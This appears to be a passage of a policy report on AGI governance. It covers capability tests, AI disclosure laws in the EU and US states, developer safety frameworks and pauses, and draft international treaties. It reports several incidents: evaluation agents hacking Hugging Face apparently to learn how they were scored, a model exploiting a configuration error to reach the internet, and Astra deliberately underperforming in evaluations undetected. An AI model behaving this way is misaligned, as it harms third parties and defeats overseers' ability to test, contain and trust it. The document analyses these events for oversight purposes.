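There is a strong case for testing models for specific dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. Experts can agree on whether a model broke into a test network much more easily than on whether it is generally intelligent. A narrow system can also be extremely dangerous. A model that could design a new pathogen but not balance a company's books would fail any reasonable test of AGI, so a protocol triggered only by AGI would not cover it. Identifying a specific ability also helps in choosing precautions. A model that is good at cyberattacks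 needs tighter isolation, whereas a finding that a model is AGI does not point to any particular precaution.

The best argument for asking whether a model is AGI is that a list of dangers covers only those somebody thought of. A model could stay just below every limit on the list but still be able to learn almost any office job in a week. No listed test would trigger any duty, yet its owner could put a million copies to work on whatever the owner chose, including the skills the testers had just found missing. A list of dangerous abilities would also miss the model's effects on jobs and on the balance of power between states.

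Calling a model AGI would not reveal its unknown dangers, as supporters of specific tests can point out, but a broad measure of ability would at least show when to search for them more thoroughly. The list of specific tests could also include one for general learning, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar job. This would bring back much of the dispute about definitions, but in a smaller and more testable form.

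A protocol would be safer if its heaviest duties depended on a system's specific abilities, including the ability to learn new ones, so that developers could not avoid those duties by disputing whether the system counts as AGI. A verdict on AGI would still be useful because investors, voters and foreign governments react to the term. Under such a protocol, validators could have told the public in September 2026 that the evidence did not support Huang's claim without changing anyone's safety duties.

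## What AI developers must disclose by law, and the incidents of 2026

A validator can only examine a system it knows about. A developer that builds AGI and keeps it for its own use has little reason to tell anyone, so whether validators find out depends largely on what the law makes the developer disclose. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for developers of the largest models, and the US government has a voluntary process. None of the four laws mentions AGI. Lawmakers wrote them to address large training runs, accidents and catastrophic risks, so a company that had built a human-level system would have to work out how they applied to it.

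### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will.

A notice can therefore fall due before training has finished. *Recital 112*, from the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this is because developers plan their training and allocate computing power well in advance. A developer that books enough chips on 1 March to pass the threshold in June has until 15 March to notify. It can still argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk.

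The Commission can also designate a model it has not been notified of, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. It may consider how the model performs in evaluations, how many people use it and which tools it can access, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. This power is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on ability, but the Commission would still have to hear about the model from somebody first.

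The Act leaves a large gap for a hidden AGI. Its definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The rules also apply only to developers that place models on the EU market. A company could probably train a model with 100 times the threshold, use it every day to design the next one and have no obligations under the Act, as long as it did not plan to sell the model in Europe.

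The Act separately requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and the EU's code of practice sets the timetable. Developers can follow the code or show compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The longest deadline is 15 days. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have missed.

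These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers include demanding access to a model, which most of the candidate validators lack.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

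- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

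A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

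SB 53 covers internal use better than the AI Act does. A large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. It must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews risks before using a model extensively internally.

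Lawmakers had considered a stricter bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes made before the bill passed included removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure, limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million minimum.

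SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who saw the results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late changes to the bill also removed contractors from its protections.

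The legislature's stated purpose is wider than the duties it created. In its findings, the legislature describes incident reports as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But an advanced capability is not in itself an incident, and a developer can build a model that has one without anyone being hurt or deceived.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of an incident and a catastrophic risk almost word for word, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

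The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under the international rules on epidemics, a government can delay its deadline by assessing an outbreak slowly. A developer in New York would find that harder, because a court could examine what its staff knew and when.

New York also requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, unless its office agrees to another schedule. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act has no whistleblower section. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for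 later ones.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines New York's 72-hour deadline and fines with California's protections for employees. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027.

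From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The voluntary White House accord is not known to contain rules like these. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's requirements, so it would not have to decide whether a model was AGI. But it can see unredacted documents, and might learn of a model that outsiders don't know about.

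### The voluntary federal process

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It told officials to design a framework by 1 August under which developers may ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". Developers may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

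A classified benchmark determines whether a model counts as a covered model. TechTarget expected the benchmark to focus on how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. A model that could do any office job but was mediocre at hacking might therefore not be covered.

The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, according to a clause quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether officials might still use the review to extract concessions from developers. It adds that the order does not mention a national standard for reporting and disclosure, which the administration had called a priority about six months earlier. The state laws will govern reporting and disclosure until Congress acts, and SB 53 does not apply where federal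 law overrides it.

The federal process does have one advantage for detecting AGI. A developer can choose to start a conversation while the model is still in development, before any incident or decision to sell it.

| | What triggers it | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ calculations, or knowing it will exceed them | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The EU's AI Office |
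| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's choice to take part | None | Federal government |

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life and the three-monthly summaries on internal use.

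### A human-level model that nobody outside knows about

Suppose a developer concludes on 1 March 2027 that its newest model is human-level. The company is based in California, has offices in New York and Chicago, and earns several billion dollars a year. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and uses it only internally, mostly for research, with no plans to sell it. The model has not harmed or deceived anyone. (The case is invented, but the three state laws would apply to a company like this.)

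| | By day 1 | By day 15 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a summary of internal risks |
| New York | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a summary of internal risks |
| Illinois | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a summary of internal risks |
| Federal process | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

**Day 1.** The 24-hour rules apply only to a critical safety incident that puts someone in imminent danger. A successful test is not one.

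**Day 15.** The 72-hour and 15-day reporting periods never start, for the same reason. Neither does the EU's two-week period, because the company is not putting the model on the European market. If it planned to sell the model there, the two weeks would have started when it learned that the training run would pass 10²⁵ calculations, probably months earlier. Discovering that the model is human-level would not create a new deadline.

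**Day 90.** The company must send a summary every three months, so the due date depends on when it sent the last one. If that was 1 March, the next is due on 1 June, which is day 92. In California, the company could instead have told the office in advance that it would report every six months, if that schedule was reasonable.

The content of the summary matters more than its date. The three states ask for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and the company could truthfully write that it had tested the model for help with weapons, autonomous crime and escape from control, and considered the risk low. The summary would not have to mention that the model could do the work of most of the company's staff, so officials could have a summary about the first AGI on file without knowing that the model was an AGI.

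If the company had not assessed the model at all, it would have nothing to summarise. It would then probably be breaking its own published framework, and California can fine it for that. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

Suppose instead that on day 20, outside any test, the model misleads the staff who monitor it in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by day 23 and to California by day 35. The model's behavior triggers the duty to report, even though its abilities have not changed.

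An employee in the example also has limited options. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher in California who went to the attorney general if she reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, but not if she believed only that the public ought to know about the model.

The laws also do little about false claims of AGI. The three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent how they follow their frameworks. A company that falsely announced AGI to attract investors would not break these rules unless it also said something misleading about risk, though it might violate securities law.

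### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage in Fortune give the main dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack | 0–2 |
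| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 |

The victim went public three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI identified its own agents four days after that. This is a problem for anyone relying on developers to report themselves. For nine days OpenAI had not established that its agents were probably responsible, and a reporting deadline cannot help until the developer knows it has something to report.

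The outside reports, including one from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and another from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, came 37 days after OpenAI's finding. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios.

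Five or six weeks is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, which suggests that a validator with the records could examine an AGI claim in a similar time. METR has no legal power to demand records, so it presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because the attack was public and the victim was another company, but a developer with a secret AGI would not face that pressure.

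### Whether the law required a report

It is hard to say whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. No deaths or injuries are known, which rules out two of the four categories. The second category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but no known damage estimate is anywhere near $1 billion. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether smaller harm is enough if the risk was catastrophic.

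The fourth category fits best. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not to provoke deception. The agents' conduct would count if they had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but both conditions are open to argument.

If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, but neither New York's law nor the reporting duty in Illinois had taken effect. The EU code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July if the rules covered the model involved, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

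The public can't easily find out what OpenAI filed in California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office must produce an annual report from January 2027, but the figures in it will be anonymised and combined. If there has been only one large incident, readers may guess whose it was, but they would learn little about it.

### Telling another country

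Another incident in 2026 involved access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and led to a hearing in the Australian parliament. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, it affected a foreign government.

The American state laws do little for a foreign government in this position. In California and Illinois, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither state lists foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but it doesn't have to. The 24-hour rule requires notice to an appropriate authority only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, which an intrusion into a website would rarely cause.

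Australia would therefore depend on its own laws, the developer's goodwill or a warning from the US government. The treaty on nuclear accidents at least requires a state to warn neighbouring countries if a release may affect them. An AGI could affect every country, so if a protocol let each developer inform only its home regulator, every other country would be in Australia's position.

Incidents like these test whether developers notify others promptly and whether outsiders can investigate afterwards, but not whether anyone can recognise AGI. METR had to establish what the agents did and why, and could do so without deciding how general their abilities were. There was also a victim who noticed the incident, but if a developer quietly built AGI, there would be no victim to alert others.

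### Early disclosure or secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to keep a discovery quiet. Early details of a security failure can help other attackers exploit it before it is fixed, and a foreign intelligence service that learns of a powerful model knows what to steal. News of an AGI might also make rivals train faster and test less. Some early reports will be wrong, and a false alarm about AGI could move markets.

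Trade secrecy seems a weaker reason for withholding at least the bare finding. A notice that a model matches experienced staff at most office jobs does not reveal how the company trained it. Developers voluntarily publish similar results when they launch products. A company using the model only internally would lose some of the commercial advantage of surprise by disclosing the finding, but other people's interest in knowing seems much greater.

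Reporting duties may also discourage testing. If a company must report its assessments, its lawyers may prefer vaguer ones. The European Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing addresses part of this problem, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the principle may not hold in practice. Compulsory testing would address more of the problem.

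Early disclosure is most justified when other people can act on the information. A company that knows its systems are under attack can close them, and another developer can check whether its own agents are behaving the same way. Hugging Face published its warning before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents, so a useful disclosure doesn't need to wait for a full explanation. With AGI, governments would need time to arrange validation and security before the developer used the system to build a stronger one.

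The state laws already contain a reasonable compromise, which is to tell officials quickly and in confidence, and the public later. This would protect most of developers' legitimate interests. But the public learns too little, since outsiders can't judge from an annual page of anonymised totals whether officials did anything. In October, 400 scientists proposed an incident register that they thought should eventually be public, which would be an improvement. A protocol could give officials a deadline, perhaps 60 days after the first notice, to publish the finding or explain why they are still withholding it.

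The compromise also needs a trigger that covers AGI. A legislature could adopt a list of test results, modelled on WHO's list of diseases, that developers must always report within 72 hours, whether or not they plan to release the model. New York might be able to do something similar without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, which could plausibly include reporting listed test results. Developers might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the act's own examples concern incidents and safety frameworks. The office also cannot enforce anything under the act before January 2027.

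## Developers' promises to stop or slow down

Under the disclosure laws, a developer could use a human-level model internally without telling anyone what it could do. Some developers have promised more than the law requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fitted the new legislation and said that some already went further. At different times it has promised to help a rival that was close to AGI, and to hold back its own models once they became dangerous enough.

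### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

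If a rival's engineers thought they had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would have to believe this estimate, which would rest on confidential results, before it stopped competing. It would also have to regard the rival as safety-conscious and accept that the rival was ahead. OpenAI is unlikely to accept that it is behind, because its president already thinks it has reached AGI. OpenAI alone would make these judgements. Competition authorities might also object to two leading companies agreeing not to compete.

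OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI gave up the cap when it became a more conventional company in 2025. It is less clear whether the clause still applies. On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new contract, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without mentioning the clause. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But Altman did not withdraw the charter, and it was still on the company's website in late June.

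Altman did write that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the clause because it has no trigger and would let OpenAI keep competing. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain why he left out the clause. One possible reason is that combining the leading developers' efforts in one project would bring AGI closer to control by a single owner. According to Euronews, Altman had written earlier that month that nobody should hold the "ring of power" that AGI represents.

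### How a capability threshold works

The charter's promise depended on how close AGI was, but developers' later promises mostly depend on specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and simplified it in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but it has no threshold for general ability.

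OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. This rule would cover a dangerous model that the company kept for its own research, a case that most disclosure laws handle badly.

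A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's top management decides, and no outsider has a vote. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the group also reports to a committee of the board. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system.

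In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws that nobody has yet discovered in many well-defended, important systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required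 it to slow development until the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI therefore acted on a suspicion and confirmed it later, which would also be the right order for an AGI protocol.

The confirmation took 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen them in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, and Astra found and exploited two others that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective isolation and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Based on this evidence, OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of "many" systems, though it is debatable whether a browser and an operating system are enough to qualify.

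Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, described the release as a change in the company's launch strategy. The public got a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, while a small group of testers got the advanced cyber features, with wider access for defenders to follow. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other filters for requests that got past the model.

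OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical once the company itself decides that the safeguards are good enough, which it did within four weeks.

Thresholds also work only if evaluations reveal what a model can do, so a model that hid its abilities could appear to be below every limit. This weakness will matter more with later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to cheat, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

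### Anthropic weakens its pledge, and Google DeepMind's alternative

At one time, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The best-known version was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if a model's abilities outgrew the company's protections.

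Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

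Imagine that Anthropic has trained a model that could help make a biological weapon, and that its security is too weak to keep thieves from copying it. Under the old policy it would have to pause. Under version 3.0 it might pause if its nearest rival were a year behind, but carry on if the rival were two months behind. (The numbers are invented.)

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but every developer can use it. If three companies are within two months of each other and each would pause only with a clear lead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer a general pause. Developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the pledge doesn't apply when outsiders would most want it to.

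Google DeepMind's framework puts more weight on early warning. Its tests have "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The early warning is useful, but the company does not say in advance what the plan must contain. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The trust is more independent of management than any body in the other two companies' procedures, though it is still part of Anthropic's governance.

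### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI had already paused internal access to one model before Astra. The model had been working on long tasks and misbehaved in ways that the usual tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. Larger pauses followed:

| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
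|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security and safety requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests and repairs |
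| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No end is known |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December |

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It seems to have told the public only when the pause was over. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it raises a top-priority alarm, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

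The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, the public could have believed that training was still paused.

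METR and Redwood Research came closest to checking OpenAI's account. On 22 October they reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. No outside organisation is known to have confirmed that the training stopped or that it was safe to restart.

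Outsiders can more easily check that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because anyone can see that a product is not on sale. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers cannot see whether OpenAI uses the model internally, and internal use would matter more if the model were AGI.

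On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's parameters, that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work.

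Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. This may be the measure most relevant to AGI, since an AGI could speed up the creation of its own successor. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, and might be able to confirm the delay if its access extends to training schedules. Without such access, outsiders could not tell whether a delay was for safety or had another cause, such as a late delivery of chips.

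### Do promises fail under competition?

The AI news site Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's February decision "The end of voluntary pauses". The companies' documents support that view. Anthropic made its pledge depend on its lead, while OpenAI left the assistance clause out of its principles and can relax its safeguards if a rival does. By 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it had announced so far were stricter, but a rule does not tightly bind a company that can rewrite it when its models reach the limit. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but that does little if the developer can publish a weaker one.

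The headline still turned out to be wrong. OpenAI slowed work on Astra partly because its own framework required it, and said in November that its September pause had hurt its competitive position (Yicai, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against the headline. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public only eleven days before the announcement.

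Competition seems to shorten pauses more than it prevents them. The longest known pause is planned to last only weeks, and every company that paused kept some work running and decided for itself when to restart. OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents that it would have been embarrassed to ignore. No developer has yet had to stop for a year while a rival caught up, so these pauses are weak evidence of how a developer would behave if its safety problem had no quick solution.

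It is also doubtful that the promises caused the pauses. Anthropic delayed its training nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, so its leaders evidently thought the delay worthwhile even without a pledge. Different leaders, or the same ones with a rival a week behind, might decide otherwise. Amodei called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks only a law can make every developer comply.

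OpenAI responded to his essay the same day by proposing a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new level. Because the cap applies to AI beyond human level, a system that only matched human intelligence would probably not trigger it.

### What a developer might owe the system

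All these promises are meant to protect people from AI. In their essay in the collection by Schneier and colleagues, Begoli and Sadovnik also ask whether an AGI would be a new form of life and what rights it would have. They note that intelligence probably does not require consciousness, so finding that a system is AGI would not settle whether it could be wronged.

Timing is a problem for a protocol because researchers would have to experiment on a system to learn whether it deserved protection, possibly from those same experiments. Isolating a model, changing its behaviour and switching it off are ordinary safety measures, but they could be serious wrongs if it had interests of its own.

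Some lawyers would avoid the question of consciousness. *AI Rights for Human Safety* defines AGI by what a system can do and argues for legal rights on the grounds of human safety. An AGI that could own property and make enforceable contracts would have something to lose from a conflict with people. This argument depends on the system having goals and on courts being able to enforce its contracts against it, neither of which is certain.

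Anthropic has gone further than other leading developers are known to have. In November 2025 it promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, without promising to act on the answers. It had already let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

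A protocol could easily adopt the first of these promises. If validators or a government ordered a developer to shut down a suspected AGI, the developer could keep an encrypted copy of the system instead of deleting it. This would preserve evidence for investigators and avoid destroying something that might later turn out to have had rights. The copy would need strong protection against theft.

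## Draft treaties that would apply once AGI is near

Developers' voluntary pauses have been short, and a national law can do little to restrain developers abroad, so researchers have drafted agreements between states. No state is known to have signed any of the three drafts described here. The drafts differ most in how much they would require before anyone has evidence of AGI.

### When states would have to act

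In September 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese, Western and other experts. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, among the signatories of the group's statement.

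IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to agree on emergency measures for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale". Developers would register their models and report incidents. States would prepare contingency plans and set tripwires that trigger a planned response. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) argues for starting early because the dangers could emerge quickly and unexpectedly.

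The more demanding duties in the Venice statement would apply only once there was evidence to trigger them. If a model passed an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability close to an agreed red line, states could forbid further training until independent experts had approved the developer's safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the system is safe. The statement does not set the thresholds. It may have had some influence, since *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says unofficial dialogues of this kind have informed later official negotiations.

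Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty. If a training run exceeded a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's information security and governance. The institutes could pause development only if they found the risks unacceptable.

The auditors would often find it hard to decide whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science. They cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would prefer more conclusive tests, such as a trial of whether beginners could do so with the model's help. Other researchers would require developers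 to prove that a model is safe. An unclear audit would then stop the training, which would continue if the rule instead required proof of danger.

The third proposal would apply without waiting for evidence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because they think such a system could quickly produce a superintelligence.

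### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft limits training by the number of calculations:

- Above 10²⁴, states ban the training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and California's disclosure law begins at 100 times as much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be present and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
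- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties presume it is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to decide whether its model is AGI, so the disputes over definitions that followed the September 2026 claims would not delay enforcement.

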